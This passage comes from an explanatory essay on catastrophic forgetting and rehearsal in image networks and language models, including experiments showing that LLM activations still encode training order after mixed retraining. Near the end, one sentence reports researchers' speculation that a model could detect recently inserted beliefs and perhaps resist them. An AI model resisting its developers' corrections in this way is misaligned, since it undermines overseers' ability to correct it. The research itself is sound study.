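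This observation supports the first of the theory's two hypotheses, that forgotten images behave like images the network never learned. But the measurement covers only the average position within S, so even without rehearsal, a trace of the old training could remain in the other 503 dimensions.

### Frozen or shrinking

The theory treats the part of the representation outside S as out of training's reach. The readout ignores it, so changing it alone leaves the loss the same, and the gradient contains no push to do so. Only weight decay still acts on it. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step multiplies this part by

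v = 1 − ηλ.

Without weight decay, v is 1 and the outside part does not change. The main ResNet runs used η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, so v is 0.99999 and the outside part halves in about 69,000 steps. Each CIFAR-100 task took roughly 15,600 steps, so I estimate that the signal would lose about 14% of its length during one later task and about three quarters over nine tasks.

Whether a probe can still separate two old classes depends on the distance between their means and on how widely their images scatter. The theory uses the ratio

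SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means and the trace adds up the variance of both classes over all directions. The difference between the means lies outside S, where it shrinks. Most of the remaining scatter lies inside S and grows with β, the squared length of the current class means. After s steps in the collapsed state, apart from constant factors,

SNR ≈ 1 / (β / v^(2s) + 1).

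If β is 1, for example, the ratio starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.2 once the outside part has halved, because v^(2s) is then a quarter. Weight decay therefore erases the old signal, but it also limits the noise by limiting β. Which effect matters more depends on the network.

One experiment gives the formula little support on the second point. In the class- and task-incremental settings, β grew with every task, apparently because new readout weights start much smaller than the existing ones. Matching their sizes stopped the growth, which should have reduced forgetting according to the formula, but the effect on forgetting and test accuracy was negligible.

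The proof also does not establish that the outside part is frozen. Suppose one number in the representation equals a parameter a, another equals a + b, and the readout uses only the first. The gradient has no component along b, as the proof requires, but every step that changes a also changes the second number. Real layers share parameters in the same way, and Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of unused rules to noise that accumulates in such shared weights.

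The rate of shrinkage is approximate too, because the derivation treats the representation as proportional to the parameters. In a plain ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by v multiplies the representation by v to the power L, so the representation would shrink about L times as fast. The normalisation layers in a ResNet cancel much of that effect. The 69,000 steps are therefore a rough timescale.

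### What a few stored examples guarantee

Rehearsal puts old classes back into the loss, so their means re-enter the active subspace. The second hypothesis is that this happens smoothly as the buffer grows. Lanzillotta and colleagues model an old class as a blend of the collapsed state it would reach with all its data and the scattered state it would reach with none. The collapsed state has weight π, between 0 and 1, which rises with buffer size, but the theory doesn't predict how fast.

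With δ for the scatter that remains within a collapsed class, the ratio becomes

SNR ≈ (r²β + v^(2s)) / (r²δ + β + v^(2s)), where r² = π² / (1 − π)².

As training continues, δ approaches zero and weight decay shrinks v^(2s) towards zero, which leaves r²β/β, which equals r². So if π is above zero, the separation between old classes doesn't disappear, however long the network trains. The abstract of the conference version, *Asymptotic analysis of shallow and deep forgetting in replay with neural collapse*, states that replay "guarantees asymptotic separability".

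But separation above zero can still be tiny. To see what the values of r² could mean, suppose the constant factors are 1 and two classes form bell curves of equal width along a single line:

| π | r² | Accuracy of the best boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 81 | Almost 100% |

With π at 0.1, the best possible boundary would do little better than chance. In a real representation, accuracy can be much higher, because the ratio includes scatter in every direction, even directions where it doesn't make the classes overlap. The theorem guarantees only the lower accuracy, so the claim that small buffers are enough in practice rests on the experiments.

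The formula for r² is somewhat uncertain. The proof in the appendix replaces π with the sum of the values for the two classes, which would make the ratio infinite when both values are 0.5. The main text's version is more sensible, and the qualitative result, a limit above zero, doesn't depend on which version is used.

It does assume that more stored examples always help. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* analyses linear regression on a sequence of tasks, with more parameters than the data can determine. Enough rehearsal eliminates forgetting in this setting, but before that point forgetting can rise as more examples are stored, even when the data contain no noise. For some tasks, this happens on average with randomly chosen examples, so unlucky choices aren't the only cause. A neural network trained by gradient descent behaved similarly. These results concern output errors, so they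 don't refute the claim about separability, but they are a good reason not to assume that π rises smoothly in every network.

### Many boundaries fit the buffer

The readout can misclassify old classes even when they remain separable and it keeps training on examples of them. Lanzillotta and colleagues think this happens because the stored examples aren't representative of those classes.

Suppose the old cats lie along a slanted line from (−3, −2) to (1, 2), with their mean at (−1, 0). The dogs lie along a parallel line from (−1, −2) to (3, 2), with their mean at (1, 0). The diagonal y = x separates the two perfectly. Now suppose training has drawn the few stored cats together at (−1, 0) and the stored dogs at (1, 0). The diagonal still separates them, but so do the vertical line x = 0 and many lines in between, and all of them can bring the training loss close to zero.

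The readout is likely to settle near the vertical line, because under neural collapse its weights align with the class means. If the animals are spread evenly along their lines, this boundary misclassifies a quarter of the cats and a quarter of the dogs. A probe trained on all the old images can find the diagonal, because its training data includes examples from the ends of both lines.

Examples in a smaller buffer collapse more tightly, probably because the network trains on each one more often. In the tenth CIFAR-100 task, about six images in every batch of 64 come from each of the ten tasks so far. Over the whole task, the network trains on each new image about 20 times and, with a 5% buffer, on each stored image about 400 times.

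The stored examples vary in fewer directions than the old classes as a whole, so the readout gets no information about the missing directions. The mean of each class's stored examples also lies too far from the common centre. Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushes the few stored examples of different classes apart.

To find out how much each error matters, they used linear discriminant analysis, which builds a classifier from summary statistics without further training. It assigns a representation z to the class c with the smallest value of

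(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of the class and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The covariance matrix describes how the images scatter around their means, including any slant. The researchers took the representations of a network that had learned all ten Tiny ImageNet tasks in the class-incremental setting, and built the classifier in four ways:

| Class means from | Covariance from | Result |
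|---|---|---|
| All images | All images | Reference |
| All images | None (equal scatter in every direction) | Sharp drop in accuracy |
| Buffer | None (equal scatter in every direction) | Further drop |
| Buffer | Buffer | Below the network's own accuracy |

The second row shows that the shape of the scatter matters a great deal. In the cat and dog example, ignoring the shape means choosing the vertical line over the diagonal. The third row isolates the error in the means. Its method amounts to assigning each image to the nearest class average, which Davari and colleagues did with five examples per class.

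The test doesn't show how much damage errors in the buffer's covariance do on their own, because no version combines that covariance with the correct means. The last row also shows that the network's readout does better than a classifier built entirely from the buffer's statistics, so the readout evidently retains or learns something useful that those statistics leave out.

The account explains quite well why larger buffers help so slowly. For a random sample of b examples, the errors in the estimated mean and covariance shrink roughly as 1/√b, so halving them takes four times as many examples. Lanzillotta and colleagues treat this only as a rule of thumb, because training on the buffer makes it less representative of the other old images. They found that the buffer's covariance had too few directions until the buffer was nearly full.

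They suggest correcting these distortions instead of storing more data, for example by preventing the stored examples from collapsing so tightly. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The theory also describes only the end of a long training run, while much of the forgetting probably begins in the first steps after a change of task. When the gap closes at full rehearsal, the two measures agree, but the network may still differ from one trained on all the data from the start.

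### Rehearsing pretraining text

Language-model developers use rehearsal too, usually by adding some general text to the fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how much general text is needed. They pretrained transformers with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of specialised text, from legal opinions to mathematics problems. They varied the amount of specialised text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of general text in the mix from 0% to 5%. They used each model's loss on general text to measure forgetting.

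Their rule of thumb is that 1% of general text is enough to prevent forgetting. Across 1,500 fine-tuning runs, they fitted the formula

L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E,

where L₀ and L are the losses on general text before and after fine-tuning, D is the number of specialised tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the proportion of general text. The other letters stand for constants fitted separately for each kind of text. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the collapse theory.) Since p appears only as a multiplier of N, rehearsal reduces forgetting as much as a larger model would. For scientific papers from arXiv, B is 544, so 1% of general text has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 6.4 times as large.

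The fitted constants also show how far the rule of thumb holds. These are the shares of the middle term that remain when p rises from zero to 1%:

| Fine-tuning text | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 4% |
| Code from GitHub | 18% |
| arXiv papers | 25% |
| Legal texts | 37% |
| Wikipedia | 49% |

So 1% nearly eliminates this term for mathematics problems but only halves it for Wikipedia. Rehearsal helps most when the fine-tuning text is unlike the pretraining data, and such text also tends to cause the most forgetting. Rehearsal does not reduce the constant E, which is around 0.05 for all these texts.

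This result is compatible with the image experiments, where good outputs needed most of the old data, because the two percentages measure different things. A 1% image buffer is a small set of pictures that the network sees repeatedly. In the language experiments, the 1% is a share of the training mix, drawn from a huge and varied corpus, so the model has little chance to collapse a few repeated examples. Bethune and colleagues also used a learning rate 30 times lower than the pretraining peak and evaluated each model when its loss on new specialised text was lowest. Both choices limit the forgetting that rehearsal has to prevent.

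The biography experiment by Zheng and colleagues is closer to the image case, because rehearsal with a substantial store of old questions still left the outputs well short of what brief retraining could recover.

Developers often have no access to the original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model itself works as well as that data for rehearsal, in both base models and models trained to follow instructions. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) examined rehearsal with a stand-in for the original data, using LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Plain LoRA fine-tuning still caused severe forgetting. Rehearsal alone cut it to about a third without making the new task harder to learn. Adding a mild penalty on changes in the model's predictions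 cut it to less than a seventh, and a stronger penalty almost eliminated it but slightly reduced new learning.

Rehearsal can even help the model learn the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) moved some of the training on general text from the first stage into the second, where the model learns from specialised data, and kept the total number of steps constant. With the best proportion of general text, the model learned as much as it otherwise would have from 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code. Bethune and colleagues saw a similar benefit when specialised text was scarce, and think general text keeps the model from overfitting.

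These language-model results all concern losses or task performance. Bethune and colleagues suggest that general text anchors useful features, but they didn't measure the features. A low average loss can also hide damage to particular knowledge. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that many individual examples can be forgotten while overall accuracy stays steady. To test whether the image results carry over to language models, researchers could fit probes at each proportion of general text and compare them with probes on a model that never had the knowledge in question.

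*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also examined whether rehearsal can make up for leaving specialised text out of pretraining. At every level of rehearsal tested, models that had the text in their pretraining mix did better in that field than models that received it only later.

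## Mixed training after training in sequence

When the buffer holds all the old data, rehearsal becomes mixed training, but the network's training history still differs from that of a network trained on the mixture from the start. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2026) tested whether this difference remains detectable. They taught a language model six groups of facts in sequence, then trained it further on all six together. A probe could still tell which facts had come first, though much less accurately than before the mixed training.

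### Six groups of renamed people

The model was Llama-3.2-1B, a published language model with about one billion parameters. The facts covered six attributes of historical figures, such as their century of birth, region and occupation. Each person's name was replaced with an alias, so Cleopatra might be called xyzab. This kept the model from answering from what it had learned about Cleopatra in pretraining. A second version of the data used more natural aliases, made from adjectives and a noun, and phrased the facts in thousands of different ways.

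Each group contained about 2,600 people, according to conference slides by Krasheninnikov (2026), and nobody was in more than one group. The researchers trained the model on the first group for five epochs, or passes through the data, then on the second group, and so on. The kinds of question were the same for every group, so the groups differed only in which people they contained and when the model was trained on them.

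The researchers then asked the model what an alias meant, without giving the answer, and recorded its activations. They fitted a linear probe to separate people in the first group from people in the last, and tested it on other people from those groups. The language model had trained on these people, but the probe hadn't, so it couldn't succeed by memorising aliases. It was right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups that were closer together in training were harder to tell apart.

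The average activations of the six groups also lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A line through the third and fifth groups put all six in the right order too, so the order wasn't just a result of drawing the line from the first group to the last. Repeating the training with new random aliases gave roughly parallel lines, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already exists in the pretrained model. The pattern is faint, though, since the plane that best fits the six averages captures only 1.1% of the variation in the individual activations.

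### Thirty epochs on the mixture

After the sixth group, the researchers shuffled all six together and trained the model for another 30 epochs, about six times as much training as the whole sequence. Every person now appeared equally often, in random order, and information about the original groups did not help the model do the task.

| Aliases | Probe accuracy after the sequence | After 30 further epochs on the mixture |
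|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Over 90% | About 63% |
| Natural | About 80% | About 60% |

Accuracy fell mostly in the first few epochs and then levelled off. The probe could still separate the groups at the end.

The probe's score of 63% could have come from some accidental difference between the people in the two groups. As a control, the researchers also trained a model on the mixture from the start. A probe on that model scored 50%, so the groups were indistinguishable when the model had never learned them separately.

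This control is stricter than the comparison network of Hess and colleagues, which was not trained on one of the tasks. Here both models were trained on the same facts, and the main difference was the order of training, so the 13 points above chance with synthetic aliases and the 10 with natural ones count as residue.

### How much is left

If we take the first score as exactly 90%, accuracy with synthetic aliases fell from 40 points above chance before the mixing to 13 points above chance afterwards, so 33% remained. With natural aliases, 10 of 30 points remained, also 33%. These percentages measure how much of the probe's success above chance remained, not how much of the information did.

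Accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to information. Someone who doesn't know which of two equally likely groups a person belongs to lacks one bit of information. If errors are equally common in both directions, a guess that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 of that bit, and one that is right 63% of the time supplies only 0.05. Another way to measure what remains is to treat the two groups as bell curves of equal width along the probe's direction and calculate how far apart their centres must be to give each accuracy.

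| Measure | Share left, synthetic aliases | Share left, natural aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy above chance | 33% | 33% |
| Distance between the centres | 26% | 30% |
| Information in each guess | 9% | 10% |

So the same result could be described as either a third or a tenth of the trace surviving. None of these figures measures all the information in the activations, because a more flexible classifier, or one that combined several layers, might find more.

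After the mixing, the probe no longer gives much evidence of when the model first learned about a particular person, but it may still give strong evidence for a set of people learned together. Suppose an investigator had 101 aliases, all from the first group or all from the last, and classified each with the 63% probe. If the probe's errors were independent, the majority answer would be right more than 99% of the time.

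### A date and not a memory

Unlike the probes in most of the earlier experiments, this one detects when the model learned about a person. It doesn't read out the occupation of a person in the first group, so a high score doesn't show that the model remembers it. The facts were back in the training data for all 30 epochs, so the model could have relearned any it had lost. The test therefore shows that retraining can leave a trace of the old sequence, but it doesn't show whether knowledge survives when training on it stops.

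Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the trace training-order recency. The name fits the model right after sequential training, when it has gone longest without training on people in the first group, but fits less well after mixed training. By then every recent epoch had included everyone, so a direction that recorded only the time since the model last trained on a person should have stopped separating the groups.

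The amount of training can't explain the difference either, since each person had five epochs in the sequence and 30 in the mixture. But the model learned the first group when it was fresh from pretraining, and the last after learning thousands of similar facts. The remaining trace may reflect the state the model was in when it first learned about someone, or the long gap before it was trained on them again.

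The researchers also found that the six groups fall in training order along the direction that separates familiar aliases from unfamiliar ones. This suggests a graded familiarity signal that weakens as the model trains on other people. Such a signal would explain the original result well, and its quick drop once everyone became familiar again, but not why the drop stopped short of 50%.

In a further experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions. For example, the model might learn someone's birth date in the first stage and their occupation in the second. This balanced the exposure to each person, and the probe was now used to predict the stage in which a particular question had appeared. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and the signal vanished entirely after mixed training. The lasting trace therefore seems to be tied to the people rather than to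 the individual training examples. However, the two tests aren't equally demanding, because a signal that starts at 60% accuracy can weaken much less before it becomes undetectable than one that starts above 90%.

### Loss, confidence and activation size

A probe might detect people from the first of two training stages because the model is less sure about them, or because their activation vectors are shorter. At the last token of the prompt, the vectors were about 4.5% longer for people from the second stage than for people from the first. But at another position the average lengths were identical, and a probe there still scored about 70%.

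Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested such explanations more thoroughly by balancing the data. They took six statistics of the activations, including their length and largest value, and divided the people into bins by all six at once. Within each bin, they dropped people at random until both stages had the same number, then fitted new probes to the remaining people. They did the same with seven statistics of the model's scores for the next token, which reflect its confidence. For comparison, they fitted probes to random subsets of the same size, because a smaller training set can lower accuracy on its own.

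Balancing lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced how varied and uncertain these were. At most positions, this lowered accuracy by several percentage points, far too little to explain the result.

*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, an outside experiment, found that in the second half of the same model, except for the last layer, a linear map from the activations could predict fairly well (R² above 0.6) how high a score the model had just given to the correct token. If the model predicts recently learned aliases better, a probe could use this score as a stand-in for the date. The balancing tests checked something similar. One set of statistics included the likelihoods of the previous tokens, and balancing those had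 almost no effect at most positions. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't quite exclude it, since small differences can remain within a bin.

A larger gap in these checks is that the researchers ran them all on a model that had trained in two stages, without the 30 mixed epochs. Confidence and activation size could be minor factors in a score of 90% and still account for much of a score of 63%. Repeating the balancing after the mixed training would settle this without a new method.

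### Removed or hidden

Thirty epochs of mixed training removed most of the trace by any of the measures above, but a linear probe can still detect the rest. If the training had removed the trace completely, the probe's accuracy would have fallen to the control's 50%. If it had only hidden the trace, the accuracy should have stayed near 90% while the model's answers about all six groups became alike.

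In a summary of the paper, Krasheninnikov (2025) was surprised that the distinction persists, because nothing in the mixed training maintains it. But nothing in the objective penalizes it either, and the researchers suggest that this is why it lasts. The loss depends on whether the model gives the right birth date, and a model can do that equally well whether or not its activations also faintly encode the training stage. The experiments don't test this conjecture directly.

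It does fit the shape of the decline. Straight after the sequence, the model had probably forgotten some facts about the first group, and mixed training would have corrected that quickly because forgetting raises the loss. Any part of the trace that came from uneven recall would disappear as the model relearned those facts. The rest could persist because removing it wouldn't improve any answers. In the grammar experiment, the representations of deleted rules persisted for a similar reason, until random noise in the updates gradually degraded them.

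It is also unclear whether the model can still use what remains of the signal. Before any mixed training, the researchers took a model that had been trained in two stages and fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the people left out of the fine-tuning, so the model can access this information, at least with some training. The researchers speculate that a model could use it to recognise beliefs that developers had recently inserted, and perhaps to resist them, but they don't claim that models use the signal in ordinary operation.

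### Longer training, weight decay and the learning rate

The thirty epochs of mixed training took only about 14,600 steps because the dataset is small. Six groups of 2,600 people with four questions each make about 62,000 examples, or some 490 steps per epoch at the batch size of 128. Luo and colleagues followed their grammar networks for up to ten million steps. The levelling-off could therefore be permanent, or it could be the start of a decline too slow to see in 14,600 steps. The learning rate was also only half the one in the main grammar experiment, and if noise causes the slow loss, halving the rate makes it take four times as long.

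The researchers also switched weight decay off, but leaving it on might have made little difference. With the common strength of 0.1 and their learning rate of 0.00005, decay acts over about 200,000 steps, or roughly 400 epochs of the mixture. In 30 epochs, a weight under decay alone would have kept 93% of its value. Testing weight decay properly would require a run more than ten times as long.

Evidence from pretraining suggests that this timescale matters. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished models, with up to 3.9 billion parameters, on each of their training batches. The loss depended on when the model had seen the batch, and they could predict the pattern in advance from how AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, averages its past updates. They measured how well the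 models retained the data, but not whether the activations encoded when the models had seen it.

The learning rate in *Fresh in Memory* also stayed constant, whereas developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Lowering it can make the order of examples matter much less, as Chen (2026) showed in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*. Chen fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers in two conventions, both correct, and changed only the order of the examples. Across eight orders that alternated between the conventions, the share of correct answers in one convention varied by 22 percentage points under a constant rate and by four under a decaying one. Luo et al. (2026; a different group from the one that ran the grammar experiments) likewise found in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*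 that decay weakens the benefit of a well-chosen order in pretraining.

Chen's results don't suggest that a decaying learning rate would have erased the trace. When the model trained on all of one convention and then all of the other, the arrangement most like the six stages, the order had a large effect under both schedules. For the same number of steps and the same starting rate, lowering the rate during the mixed phase might well preserve more of the trace, because the later updates would be smaller and would undo less of what the model learned in sequence. This is a guess, since Chen measured answers and not activations.

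### Order in much larger training runs

The mixed-training test used a one-billion-parameter model and a rather artificial dataset. The basic finding, that a probe can separate early from late groups, also held in Qwen2.5 models. The researchers worked with models of up to eight billion parameters. An earlier workshop version, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, relied mainly on two training stages and reported similar accuracies. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 with its main figures unchanged. No independent replication of the mixed-training test seems to have been published by October 2026.

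The closest support comes from a study of a different trace. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, wanted to prove that one language model derives from another. They used the fact that models give slightly higher probabilities to text they saw later in training. For each of many training texts, they compared the model's log-probability with that of an independent model and calculated the correlation

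ρ( log[μ(x) / μ₀(x)], t ),

where μ(x) is the probability the tested model gives to the text x, μ₀(x) is the probability the independent model gives to it, and t is the position of the text in the training order. The correlation ρ compares ranks, so it measures whether later texts tend to have higher relative probabilities. Because developers shuffle the data, a model that did not come from this training run should show no correlation beyond chance.

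The correlations were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but clearly detectable with up to a million texts. Some models in the Pythia family had trained on their whole dataset once and then on part of it again in a new random order. The order of the first pass was still detectable in the finished models and in most versions that others had fine-tuned. In OLMo, another open model, the order of the first pass was still detectable after training on 544 billion more tokens, and in a later version after 2.3 trillion.

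This trace is in the outputs, so it doesn't confirm that activations record when a text was learned. It does show that the original order can remain detectable after later training on reshuffled data, at a scale far beyond six groups of aliases. It also casts some doubt on the claim that mixed training completely removed the signal for individual questions. If the two variables were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.1 would distinguish the earlier half of the texts from the later half only about 53% of the time, and a correlation of 0.01 would be barely better than guessing. A probe tested on a few thousand people could easily miss a signal that small.

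Larger models appear to keep a stronger trace of training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared Pythia models after further pretraining and found the order much easier to detect in the 6.9-billion-parameter model than in those with 1.4 billion or fewer. They also trained a model with only three million parameters on short stories for ten epochs, reshuffling the stories each time. The order of the stories in an epoch generally remained detectable for at least three more epochs, then often faded. If activations behave in the same way, a larger model would keep more than the 63% that Llama-3.2-1B kept, and a small enough one might lose the trace altogether.

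These results are compatible with *Pythia* (2023), which introduced that family of models and found that training order has little effect on memorisation. Its test counted only passages that a model could continue word for word. Few passages come close to that threshold, so a slight rise in probability for those seen later in training would hardly change the count.
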